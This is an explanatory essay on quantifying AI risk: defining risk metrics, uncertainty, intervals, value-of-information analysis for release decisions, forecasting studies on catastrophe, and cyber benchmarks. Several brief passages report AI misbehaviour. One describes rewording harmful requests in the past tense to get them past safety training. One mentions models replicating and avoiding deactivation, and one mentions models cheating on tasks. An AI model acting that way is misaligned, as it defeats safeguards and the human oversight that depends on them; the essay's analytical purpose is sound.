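# Uncertainty in AI risk estimates: choosing metrics that inform decisions and checking risk models

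## What does an AI risk estimate claim, and what can be uncertain in it?

An AI risk estimate gives the probability of a defined harm from an AI system over a defined period, or how much of that harm to expect on average over the period. Developers use these estimates to decide whether to release a model and with what protections, regulators to decide which systems to supervise, and insurers to set premiums. The methods come mostly from older industries, above all nuclear power, where engineers in the 1970s began to calculate the chance of accidents that had never happened.

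A risk metric is more loosely defined than a risk estimate. It is any quantity that people can measure and treat as evidence about possible harm, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill or a count of reported incidents. Turning a metric into an estimate takes further information, often a lot of it.

Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recalled that the Society for Risk Analysis, when it was new, set up a committee to define "risk". After four years the committee gave up and suggested that each author define the word in his own way. Much later work, including work on AI, starts from the definition that Kaplan and Garrick (1981) had already proposed in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They wrote that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does happen. Each scenario s has a probability p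 and a damage x, and the risk is the whole list of these triplets, R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}.

### One hazard, several numbers

Suppose a firm lets an AI agent (a model that acts through software instead of only answering questions) make payments for it. The figures below are invented, and for simplicity, at most one of the three mishaps can occur in a year.

| What can happen | Probability per year | Loss |
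|---|---|---|
| The agent pays a false invoice | 20% | €10,000 |
| A fraudster talks the agent into a large transfer | 4% | €500,000 |
| The agent corrupts the payment records and business stops for a week | 0.5% | €10 million |

The firm can report this list in at least four ways. The first is a probability, which is a 24.5% chance of some incident in a year. The second is a rate, which also requires the exposure, meaning the amount of use in which an incident could have happened. At a million payments a year, the agent causes about one incident per four million payments. The third is the expected loss, which is the sum of each probability times its damage. This is €2,000 + €20,000 + €50,000, or €72,000 a year. The fourth is an exceedance probability, the chance of losing more than a stated amount, which is 4.5% for €100,000 and 0.5% for €1 million. Kaplan and Garrick drew this last form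 as a curve over all possible amounts and called it the risk curve.

Expected loss is the popular choice, and TU Delft's textbook chapter *Definition of Risk* gives it before the more general definition. It also discards the most information. A second agent with a 72% chance of losing €100,000, and no other way to fail, has the same expected loss as the first but no chance of costing €10 million. That difference might not matter to an insurer with thousands of such policies, but it should matter a great deal to a firm that a €10 million loss would bankrupt. Kaplan and Garrick disliked the phrase "probability times consequence" for this reason and preferred "probability and consequence". Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, also calls the expected value insufficient for a decision-maker who gives extra weight to extreme losses. The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination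 of the probability of harm and its severity. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that if "combination" means multiplication, an extremely severe but very improbable harm can count as minimal risk.

Their article also shows how much a risk estimate depends on the choice of event. A harm with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in each conversation is negligible per conversation. Over a year with a million independent conversations, the chance that it happens at least once is 63%, and with ten million it is above 99.99%. Both descriptions are correct, but a provider who wants a lenient classification will prefer the per-conversation figure. Gasiola and colleagues call this kind of selection "risk hacking". An estimate is close to meaningless without its unit, such as per conversation, per user or per year.

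### Chance and ignorance

An estimate can be uncertain in two ways, which Paté-Cornell explains with a die. If the die is fair, each face has a probability of 1/6, but nobody can say which will come up. This is aleatory uncertainty, the chance variation that remains even when the process is fully understood. If the die may be loaded, the probabilities themselves are uncertain. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge.

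Language models involve both aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. A model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same request may produce 999 harmless answers and one harmful one. Even a tester who knew that the rate of harmful answers was exactly 1 in 1,000 could not predict whether the next answer would be harmful. More often, the tester does not know whether the rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100, and further tests help reduce this epistemic uncertainty. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) also lists better data, model refinement, expert judgement and validation as ways to reduce it. Whether the reduction is worth the effort depends on the value of the information to the decision.

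Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that the uncertainty about advanced AI is largely epistemic, meaning that it comes from missing knowledge rather than chance. There is little historical data, outsiders lack access to the systems, and training produces models whose inner logic even their developers cannot read from a design. More knowledge could reduce this uncertainty, but they expect most of it to persist for as long as developers build models as they do now.

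Kaplan and Garrick separated the two kinds using what they called "probability of frequency". A person asked about the next toss of a coin gives one number, but she gives a probability curve when asked what share of 10,000 tosses will be heads, because that share is a fact about the world that she does not yet know. A tester could use this format to say that the rate of harmful answers is probably near 1 in 1,000, with a 10% chance that it exceeds 1 in 100.

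*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which presents nine models of AI-aided cyber attacks, plots curves over the *mean* annual risk. The width of these curves shows how unsure the experts were about the average year, not how much a bad year differs from a good one. Anyone who reads the upper end of a curve as the worst year will usually underestimate how bad that year could be.

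### Where the ignorance sits

The simplest case is uncertainty about a parameter, one number in the model. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an evaluator who estimates the chance that a model produces inaccurate information as 25% to 50%, rather than 40%. Analysts can carry such a range through to the result, most often by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for every uncertain input.

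Ranges on a model's inputs don't capture uncertainty about its structure, which is how it combines those inputs. Suppose a developer screens users' requests with one filter and the model's answers with another, and tests show that each misses 10% of harmful material. Multiplying the two rates gives 1% that gets past both, but this is right only if the filters fail independently. If the phrasing that fools the first also tends to fool the second, the true figure could be close to 10%, even though both measured rates are accurate. The correct rule is p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B given A), where A and B are misses by the first and second filters, and testing each filter alone doesn't measure the second factor. Paté-Cornell treats such dependencies as critical to the whole method, while Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook them.

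A risk model can also leave out scenarios. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes research showing that rewording a harmful request in the past tense could get it past an AI model's safety training. A misuse risk model made before that discovery, which treated the AI model's refusals as a dependable barrier, would have omitted this route.

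Critics also complained that the large American reactor study of 1975 had an incomplete list of scenarios, and Kaplan and Garrick thought the complaint valid. Their remedy was to add a category called "other" and give it a probability like any other. Nothing in this category has happened yet, or it would have its own entry, and analysts can use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, to work out how much that should change the estimate. Kaplan and Garrick added that incompleteness is no argument against one option in particular, because the analysis of every alternative is incomplete too. Both points seem weaker for AI than for reactors. A year without incidents from one model is weak evidence about a more capable successor, and a familiar option probably has fewer unlisted scenarios than a new one.

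### What an interval means

Estimates often come with a range, and ranges that look alike can mean different things. Suppose a tester sends a model 1,000 harmful requests and gets 10 harmful answers, a rate of 1%.

The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The 95% means that if testers repeated the exercise many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. People often misread it as the probability that the true rate lies in this particular interval.

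A Bayesian credible interval does give that probability, but the analyst has to supply a prior, a judgement of how plausible each rate was before the test. With a flat prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, the credible interval here is almost the same, 0.5% to 1.8%. If an earlier version of the model gave 2 harmful answers to 2,000 requests, and the analyst counts that test as equally relevant, the interval becomes roughly 0.2% to 0.7%. This barely overlaps the first interval, even though the new test's results are the same.

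An expert might instead offer a plausible range, "somewhere between 0.3% and 5%". This can take in things that no count of test answers covers, for instance how real users differ from testers. Unless the expert attaches a probability to it, however, nobody can tell whether a true rate of 6% would count as a shock or a near miss. (Some theories replace the single probability with a pair, Belief and Plausibility, for cases where the evidence is this thin.)

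An interquartile range runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile of a set of values, and its meaning depends on what those values are. If they come from one forecaster's own distribution, she thinks the truth is as likely to lie inside the range as outside it. If they are the best guesses of a panel, the range contains the middle half of those guesses and measures how much the panelists disagree. Experts who share a mistake will therefore produce a narrow range around the wrong value.

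A narrower interval does not necessarily reflect better knowledge. For a normal distribution, the 95% interval is nearly three times as wide as the interquartile range. An analyst can convert one into the other, but no formula converts disagreement among panel members into a confidence interval.

Assessors can also abuse the choice of which end of a range to report. Gasiola and colleagues note that a cautious assessor will use the upper bound of a harm's probability and a lenient one the lower. They also worry that a provider who has observed no harm may report a probability of zero, and so gain from collecting little data. This is a fair concern about point estimates, but a properly stated interval removes most of the advantage because less data gives a higher upper limit. If no harmful answers are observed, the upper 95% limit is about 0.3% after 1,000 trials and about 3% after 100.

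A forecaster is calibrated if the probabilities they give match how often the events happen. For example, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% probability happens. Calibration describes a series of estimates, so a single estimate is not enough to establish it.

### Why a capability threshold is not a risk estimate

AI developers' safety frameworks, which set out their release rules, mostly avoid risk estimates. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that the most common approach is capability thresholds, which take the form "if the model can do X, apply safeguard Y". In an example from Bengio and colleagues, if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer adds stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring.

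Suppose 20 groups a year attempt some attack, each with a 1% chance of succeeding unaided and a 3% chance with help from a model that can do X. The expected number of successes is 0.2 a year without the model, which is the baseline, and 0.6 with it. The uplift, the change that access to the model causes, is therefore 0.4. If safeguard Y keeps half the groups from getting any help, the expected number of successes falls from 0.6 to 0.4. Multiplying that number by the damage from one success gives the expected loss per year. A test showing that the model can do X gives at most a hint about the 3%. It doesn't measure how many groups there are, how often they succeed without help, how much damage a success does, or how many groups the safeguard keeps from getting help.

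According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), risk depends not only on a model's capabilities but also on how many malicious actors there are, how able and willing they are to use the model, and how well society has prepared. Touzet and colleagues describe capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not its output. Other industries set limits on the estimated risk itself. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable.

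A decent argument for capability thresholds is that developers can test for them. Koessler and colleagues judged AI risk estimates too unreliable to decide releases. They recommended that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. Under that scheme, risk estimates still inform the choice of capability threshold. If a developer skips that step, its choice still depends on a judgement about likelihood and harm, but outsiders cannot examine that judgement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 0% on stating its risk tolerance as a quantified severity times a quantified probability, because the framework attached no numerical probability to any specific risk.

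Bengio and colleagues found the same across the field in February 2026. They write that the frameworks "typically do not use explicit quantitative risk thresholds", unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. Bengio and colleagues list probabilistic risk assessment among the methods that researchers have adapted to advanced AI, but they describe a lack of mostly the inputs it needs. Research on how to measure capabilities and real-world impacts is "immature and fragmented", and there is little evidence on how to measure the severity, prevalence and timing of emerging risks. Computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. There is also no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision, before a release, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

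## When does a measurement change a decision?

A developer that doubts its risk estimate can usually run another test, but tests take time and money, and some can't change what the developer does next. Decision analysis, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, has a method for working out how much a test is worth before running it. The method goes back to work by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, and by Ronald Howard, in the 1960s.

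### The value of information

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give a compact definition. Let Y be the unknown fact, d the decision and L(Y, d) the loss that follows. Someone who has to choose now picks the decision with the lowest expected loss, which is

L₀ = min E[L(Y, d)],

where E averages over whatever is unknown and min picks the best d. Someone who first sees the result of a test S can pick a different d for each result. The value of the test is the amount by which this lowers the expected loss:

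v(S) = L₀ − E[min E[L(Y, d) | S]].

A perfect test reveals Y, so the expected value of perfect information is L₀ − E[min L(Y, d)]. This is the most that any test of Y can be worth. A test's value is never negative for someone who uses it well, because they can always ignore the result.

A measurement has decision value only if at least one possible result would change the choice. If the same decision is best after every possible result, choosing after the measurement gives the same expected loss as choosing before it, so v(S) is zero.

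### A release decision

Suppose a developer has a model ready for release but worries that it would give attackers serious uplift. (The figures are again invented.) The developer puts the chance of serious uplift at 10%, and releasing a model that provides it would cost $300 million. Delaying until stronger safeguards are ready costs $20 million and avoids that loss. Releasing now has an expected loss of $30 million (10% × $300 million), so delay is better. The break-even probability, at which the two options are equally good, is $20 million ÷ $300 million, or about 6.7%.

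With perfect information, the developer would delay only if the model had serious uplift. The delay would cost $20 million and has a 10% chance of being needed, so the expected loss would be $2 million. Perfect information is therefore worth $20 million − $2 million, or $18 million.

A real test might flag 80% of models with serious uplift (its sensitivity) but also 20% of models without it (its false-positive rate). Of 1,000 models like this one, 100 have serious uplift. The test flags 80 of these, along with 180 of the other 900. A flagged model has a 31% chance (80/260) of serious uplift, so the developer delays it. Of the 740 models that pass, 20 have serious uplift. That is 2.7%, which is below the break-even probability, so the developer releases models that pass. The average loss per model is (260 × $20 million + 20 × $300 million) / 1,000, or $11.2 million, and the test is worth $8.8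 million.

If the test's sensitivity drops to 40% and its false-positive rate stays at 20%, it flags 40 of the 100 models with serious uplift and the same 180 others. A flag raises the probability of serious uplift to 18%, and the developer delays, as it would have done without the test. A pass lowers the probability to 60 in 780, or 7.7%, which is still above the 6.7% threshold, so the developer also delays. The test provides evidence about the model, but it has no value for this decision because the developer delays whatever the result.

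A developer that treats any pass as permission to release would lose an average of $22.4 million with this test, $2.4 million more than if it delayed every model without testing. At this false-positive rate, a pass justifies a release only if the test's sensitivity is above about 49%. Raising the sensitivity from 20% to 40% therefore has no value for this decision, while each percentage point above 49% is worth $280,000.

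### Why a narrower interval may not help

A measurement can change this developer's decision only if it could move the estimate across 6.7%, though people often treat a narrower interval as the goal. Suppose its experts put the chance of serious uplift anywhere from 7% to 30%, with an average of 10%. A study that narrowed the range to between 9% and 11% would have no value for this decision, because delay is the better choice at every point in the original range.

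Now suppose half the experts say 4% and half say 9%, and the developer gives the two figures equal weight. The average is 6.5%, so the developer releases, with an expected loss of $19.5 million. A study that settled which figure was right would lead it to delay if the answer was 9%, and this is worth $3.5 million. Resolving a gap of 5 points is valuable here, whereas narrowing a range of 23 points was not. (Finding out whether the model actually has serious uplift would be valuable in both cases. These studies only improve the probability.)

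Decision uncertainty also peaks at a different probability from ordinary uncertainty. The developer would be least sure about the model at a probability of 50%, but perfect information would then be worth only $10 million, compared with $18.7 million at the break-even probability. A useful test can leave the developer less sure. For example, a flag from the 80% test raises the probability from 10% to 31%, which is closer to 50%.

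### What a test costs, and what it adds

A test is worth running only if its value exceeds its price plus the cost of waiting for the result. Suppose the $20 million is the cost of a ten-week delay, at $2 million a week, and the 80% test takes three weeks while work on the safeguards continues. If the test flags the model, the three weeks count towards the ten-week delay. If the model passes, the developer has lost $6 million by waiting. Since 74% of models pass, the expected cost of waiting is about $4.4 million, or half the value of the test. If the test took six weeks, it would no longer be worth running.

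The value of a test also depends on what the developer already knows. Amin and colleagues define the marginal value of a signal A, for someone who already has information H, as v(A, H) − v(H). They prove that this can be any multiple of the signal's value on its own, from zero upwards. In their example of a large multiple, neither a doctor's observations nor an AI system's analysis is enough alone to justify treating a rare disease, but the two together are.

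The 40% test shows the same effect. One such test is worth nothing. If the developer has two and their errors are independent, a model that passes both has a 5.9% chance of serious uplift, which is below the break-even probability. The developer therefore releases the model, and the pair of tests is worth about $1.4 million. If the second test misses exactly the models that the first one misses, a second pass leaves the probability at 7.7%. A developer that wrongly assumed independence would still release the model and lose the same $2.4 million as before. Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect and show that it can make an informative signal harmful. Analysts can use the same formula to calculate the value of resolving one risk factor in a larger model.

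### One test, several decisions

Regulators and insurers may use the same test result for their own decisions. Suppose the $300 million is only the developer's share and the total harm from serious uplift would be $2 billion. If a regulator counts all of that harm and puts the cost of delay at the same $20 million, her break-even probability is 1%. A model that passes the 80% test still has a 2.7% chance of serious uplift, so she would delay it whether it passed or failed. The test therefore has no value to her, although it was worth $8.8 million to the developer. With the same false-positive rate, it would have to catch about 93% of models with serious uplift before a pass changed her decision.

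An insurer that covers the developer's $300 million loss has to set a price, and almost any test result changes it. Even the 40% test changes the expected payout on a release, from $30 million to $23 million after a pass or $55 million after a flag. A developer that chooses tests only for its own decision will therefore skip some that others need, and may publish results that can't help them.

### Looking for questions that would change minds

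The release example involves a definite decision whose possible losses are known. People who disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 don't have a decision like that to work from, and they can't wait until then to see who was right. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, therefore looked for events observable by 2030 that would most change people's minds about the risk of a catastrophe by 2100.

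*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find the source of their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran it in April and May 2023. The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, and two domain experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were domain experts whom FRI found through its funder, Open Philanthropy, and through the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

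The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The concerned group's median probability fell from 25% to 20% during the project, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The groups' arguments had even less effect than these small shifts suggest, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates gave a different reason: since GPT-4 came out, the public and policymakers had been paying more attention to the dangers of AI. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was not the main reason they still disagreed.

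The participants proposed questions that might divide them, and FRI collected forecasts on the best 33. Participants made most of these forecasts in about ten minutes. For each question C, they gave the probability of a "yes" and the probability of the catastrophe U given a "yes". Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated the probability of U given a "no".

They scored each question by how much its answer would reduce a person's uncertainty on average. Their measure of uncertainty is entropy, H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0% or 100% and highest at 50%. The score is

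H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U | C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U | not C))].

Dividing by H(P(U)) expresses the score as a percentage of its maximum, where 100% means that the answer would reveal whether the catastrophe happens. Suppose a participant gives the catastrophe a 25% chance and a "yes" answer a 20% chance, and would lower the catastrophe estimate to 6.2% after a "yes" and raise it to 29.7% after a "no". The question then scores about 5%.

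FRI's score, which it calls the value of information, measures changes in belief and involves no practical decision. Amin and colleagues show how such changes relate to decisions. Their v(S) equals the expected reduction in entropy when the only decision is which probability to state and the loss is a logarithmic penalty for error. For other decisions, the two quantities can differ. The 40% test in the release example would score 2.8% on FRI's scale, but it had no value to the developer.

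### What the questions explained

That 2.8% is higher than the median score of any question resolving by 2030 in the adversarial collaboration. The concerned group's best question, at 2.43%, was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would halve their probability of catastrophe. The same question had a median score of zero among the skeptics. A question about a year-long declared war between major powers scored 2.04% in the concerned group. The skeptics' best question, at 1.15%, was whether the median superforecaster in 2030 would put the probability of extinction from AI at 5% or more. Both groups would learn most from a change of mind among people like themselves.

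The median score was zero in both groups for six questions, including whether American economic growth would average at least 4% a year to 2030 and whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before deployment. Individual scores varied a good deal, though. When Rosenberg and colleagues took each participant's highest-scoring question, the median score was 5.3% among the concerned and 9.5% among the skeptics.

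Some events that would alarm the skeptics also scored poorly because the skeptics thought them so unlikely. If AI systems killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, the median skeptic would raise the probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.3%, but gave this about a 0.2% chance of happening. A low score on this scale is a poor reason to stop watching for an event, particularly if watching takes few resources.

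A separate measure, the value of discrimination, gives the expected reduction in disagreement between two people. The best question on this measure was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". Rosenberg and colleagues work through the pair of participants with the median score, one at 22.9% and the other at 0.2%. After a "yes" the gap between them would grow from 22.7 points to 30.3, because the concerned participant would move much further. After a "no" it would shrink to 19.2. They considered a "no" more likely, and the expected reduction came to 5.35% of the disagreement, or about 1.2 points. (FRI calculates this on a logarithmic scale. Weighting the two gaps directly gives about 1 point.)

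The effect is so small partly because a coherent forecast has to equal the average of the forecasts a person might hold later, weighted by their probabilities. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can therefore put at most a 10% chance on it ever reaching 1%, whatever the evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute makes the related point that if a single question could be expected to settle a large disagreement between two people, they would already disagree less.

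Evidence by 2030 could have a larger effect than the 5% suggests. FRI didn't ask how people would react to several answers together, and many of the events are probably correlated. Much of the disagreement was also about timing. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of severe harms, the medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics.

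It is also unclear how much of the gap matters for decisions. One skeptic told FRI that the policy response to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should be the same as to a 25% chance, because both are far too high. If the skeptic is right, both probabilities are above the break-even point for the policies in question, and evidence that only moved people between them would not change the decision. The same evidence could change the decision for someone who sets the break-even point at 5%.

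### Conditional trees

In a parallel project, FRI tried to produce better questions by interviewing experts. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews of about an hour with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named the events that would change this probability most, each at least 10% likely to happen by a given date, usually 2030, 2050 or 2070. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram whose branches show how the probability of extinction changes depending on whether each event happens.

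FRI's staff turned the answers into 75 questions with exact criteria. Eight superforecasters rated them all, spending about a minute on each, and the researchers chose a short list partly based on these ratings. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each short-listed question, while 11 experts answered three or six each. For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten of the most popular AI questions on public forecasting platforms.

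The table gives some of the highest scores from the two projects. The scores from Rosenberg and colleagues are medians, and those from McCaslin and colleagues are means, which a single very high score can pull up.

| Project | Group | Question | Year | Percentage of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenberg and colleagues | Skeptics | Median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 2030 | 1.15% |
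| Rosenberg and colleagues | Concerned | Three of five alignment researchers halve their estimates | 2030 | 2.43% |
| McCaslin and colleagues | Superforecasters | AI systems shut many people out of their money, elections, free movement, the internet, or certain housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.55% |
| McCaslin and colleagues | Superforecasters | AI kills over a million people unintentionally and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 6.34% |
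| McCaslin and colleagues | Experts | AI systems shut many people out, as above | 2030 | 1.26% |
| McCaslin and colleagues | Experts | No highly capable general AI passes tests of alignment | 2070 | 14.71% |

The new questions that resolve by 2030 scored nine times as high on average as the popular ones for the same period (p = 0.025). For later questions the ratio was eleven, but this difference was not statistically significant. The popular questions are fairly easy to beat, because most people who forecast on them aren't trying to learn about extinction. The same superforecasters had also helped select the new questions for their informativeness, which gives those questions a further advantage.

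The evidence for the ranking of individual questions is even weaker. No two questions differed significantly, and the 3.55% in the table comes largely from one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. McCaslin and colleagues present the scores as a demonstration of the method and warn against putting much weight on them.

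Perhaps the most useful result for decision-makers is that the experts' average score was 0.63% for questions that resolve by 2030 and 5.9% for those that resolve later (p = 0.043). On these figures, the experts expect most of what they could learn from such events to come after 2030, too late to inform policies set before then.

Seven of the superforecasters also considered all 16 combinations of outcomes for four high-scoring events. If all four events happened, their average probability of extinction would be 10.7 times as high, and if none did, it would be 0.3 times as high. This suggests that several answers together could change people's estimates much more than one answer could. But the starting average in this survey was 0.94%, up from 0.25% some months earlier, because two of the seven had raised their estimates about fourfold. Changes that large make it hard to draw conclusions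 from the smaller updates that people predicted for single questions.

### Checking a conditional forecast

All these scores depend on conditional forecasts, which are forecasts of one event assuming another happens. They are difficult to check because a forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. If METR doesn't find the dangerous capabilities by 2030, nobody can score what participants predicted for a world in which it did. Even when the condition comes true, the outcome may not be known until 2100. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public series with ten of FRI's questions, ends in July 2100.

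McCaslin and colleagues propose a quicker check. Once the 2030 questions resolve, FRI could ask the participants again for their probability of extinction and compare it with what they had predicted it would be. This would show whether participants know what would change their minds, but not whether the change makes them more accurate. Researchers have little evidence on how accurate forecasts are over the long periods that extinction questions cover, whether or not the forecasts are conditional.

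The forecasts do have to be coherent. The probability of extinction must be at least P(C) × P(U | C), because extinction after the event is only one way for extinction to happen. Someone who gives extinction 1%, the event 20%, and extinction after the event 10% is being inconsistent, since the last two forecasts imply at least a 2% chance of extinction. Many of the superforecasters made this mistake at first, and the survey prompted them to revise. Revising removes the contradiction, but the new forecasts may still be wrong.

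Conditional forecasts are also easy to mistake for causal ones. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of an opposition party that wins an election because the economy is already bad. The economy may stay bad after the election, so a forecast of a weak economy if the opposition wins could be correct even if the party's policies do no harm. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most of their participants gave this kind of forecast, which takes into account everything an event would reveal about the world. New AI regulations might lower the risk but also be a sign that AI had become more dangerous. These could cancel out in a forecast, so the zero score for mandatory testing doesn't show that participants thought testing would be useless.

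The distinction between predicting an outcome and causing it matters less for a measurement than for a policy. The developer only needs to know how likely serious uplift is when its test raises a flag, because the flag doesn't cause the uplift. A government deciding whether to require tests needs to know what the requirement would change.

After talking to people at FRI, Alexander reports that AI forecasters may eventually help because they can work through far more combinations of conditions than a person would tolerate. But the AI systems FRI tested about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. FRI is now studying the problem with the strategy game *Freeciv*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on many times, so they can see what happens with and without the change and measure its causal effect directly. The real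 world is harder to forecast than a game, and it isn't yet clear how well the results will carry over.

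## Which AI metrics say most about harm, and how precise are they?

The developer in the release example knew its test's sensitivity and false-positive rate. Developers rarely know these figures for real tests of AI models, because nobody has a set of models with known effects on attackers to try the tests on. A developer can still ask how much of the path to harm a test covers and how much its result might vary between runs.

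### Four kinds of metric

The easiest metric to obtain is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. Cybench, for example, has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, where the solver exploits a weakness in a system to find hidden data. A simulated end-to-end task is more demanding because the model has to carry out a whole attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, a full attack has 32 steps and would take people about 20 hours.

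In a controlled uplift trial, researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without a model and compare how well the two groups do. Testers can also count how often a model does something its operator didn't want, such as cheating on a task or attacking a system outside the exercise.

| Metric | Link in the path to harm | What an analyst must still assume | A decision it could change |
|---|---|---|---|
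| Benchmark score | A skill that one or more steps require | Attackers can make use of the skill and can manage the other steps | Whether to run a more demanding test |
| Simulated end-to-end task | The model's chance of completing a chain of steps | Real targets are no harder than the simulated one | Who may use the model, and with what safeguards |
| Controlled uplift trial | The change in people's success that access causes | Attackers resemble the volunteers, and the tasks resemble an attack | Whether models of that generation need special safeguards |
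| Rate of unwanted behaviour | How often a model itself starts a harmful sequence | Ordinary use resembles the test, and a known share of these acts does damage | How much freedom and supervision to give an agent |

The assumptions in the third column can be large. On "The Last Ones", the attacker starts with access to an undefended network, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, and couldn't say how the model would do against good defences.

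Of the four metrics, a controlled trial is the most informative about deliberate harm. It is designed to measure directly how much access to a model raises an attacker's chance of success, whereas a benchmark measures a skill that might raise it. Trials of human attackers are no use for unintended harm, where the rate of unwanted behaviour is the closest measure.

The more informative tests also cost more and go out of date faster. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes uplift studies and red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model misbehave, as the most comprehensive options. It uses benchmarks instead because they are cheap to run on any model. An uplift study covers only the models its volunteers used, which developers soon replace.

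### Choosing an indicator

Murray and colleagues work at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management. They call a measurement a key risk indicator if analysts use it to infer the value of a risk factor, such as an attacker's chance of success. (The later section on cyber models explains how SaferAI turned scores into estimates of damage.) The researchers look for five properties in a benchmark.

The benchmark should be unsaturated, meaning the best models score well below the maximum, because a test that every model passes can't distinguish between them. It should be credible, meaning researchers accept it as a good measure. Its tasks should be relevant to the steps of the attack. Its scoring should be stable, which rules out using another AI model as the judge, since changing the judge would make old scores useless for comparison. Its tasks should also be rankable by difficulty, so that SaferAI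 can ask experts, for each level, how likely the attack is to succeed if that is the hardest task a model can do.

For its cyber models, SaferAI examined 24 benchmarks and kept two, Cybench and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software vulnerabilities. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* acknowledges that neither covers social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving access or information, so SaferAI infers values for those steps from hacking scores. Cybench ranks the difficulty of its tasks by how quickly the fastest human team solved them, but a tedious task can take a long time without being hard. BountyBench has no reliable difficulty ranking, so the researchers had an AI model produce one and asked an expert to check part of it.

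The criteria can also conflict. SaferAI judges credibility partly by how often researchers cite a benchmark and whether prominent leaderboards include it. But developers have good reason to improve their scores on a well-known benchmark, and its tasks are more likely to appear in training data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% of Cybench and Claude 4.5 about 60%, so a benchmark can quickly become too easy to measure further progress.

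A regulator needs to know more than whether an indicator is good, because the developer has to pay for the test. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, start from a principle of EU law under which a measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. They propose four criteria for whether an evaluation is informative enough to be suitable:

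- *Realistic*: it reflects real conditions, such as incomplete information and human error.
- *Sensitive*: it can detect meaningful changes in performance, so it is neither saturated nor so hard that every model fails.
- *Specific*: it has a close enough connection to the risk in question.
- *Rigorous*: it follows the standards of measurement science, including validity and reliability.

An evaluation is necessary if no other evaluation gives at least as much information with less burden. The burden includes money, computing power, staff time and intrusion, such as access to sensitive parts of the model. An evaluation is balanced if its burden doesn't clearly outweigh what the regulator learns, given how risky the model seems and how large the company is.

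Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to harder ones only if the model passes. In their example, a regulator tests whether a model can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in open-source software, starting with HonestCyberEval, a benchmark that shows the model which section of code contains the weakness. Success on this benchmark is only a weak sign of danger because real attackers get no such hint, but a model that fails with the hint is unlikely to succeed without it. If the model passes, the regulator might require BountyBench, and then CyberGym, which has many more tasks and costs more to run.

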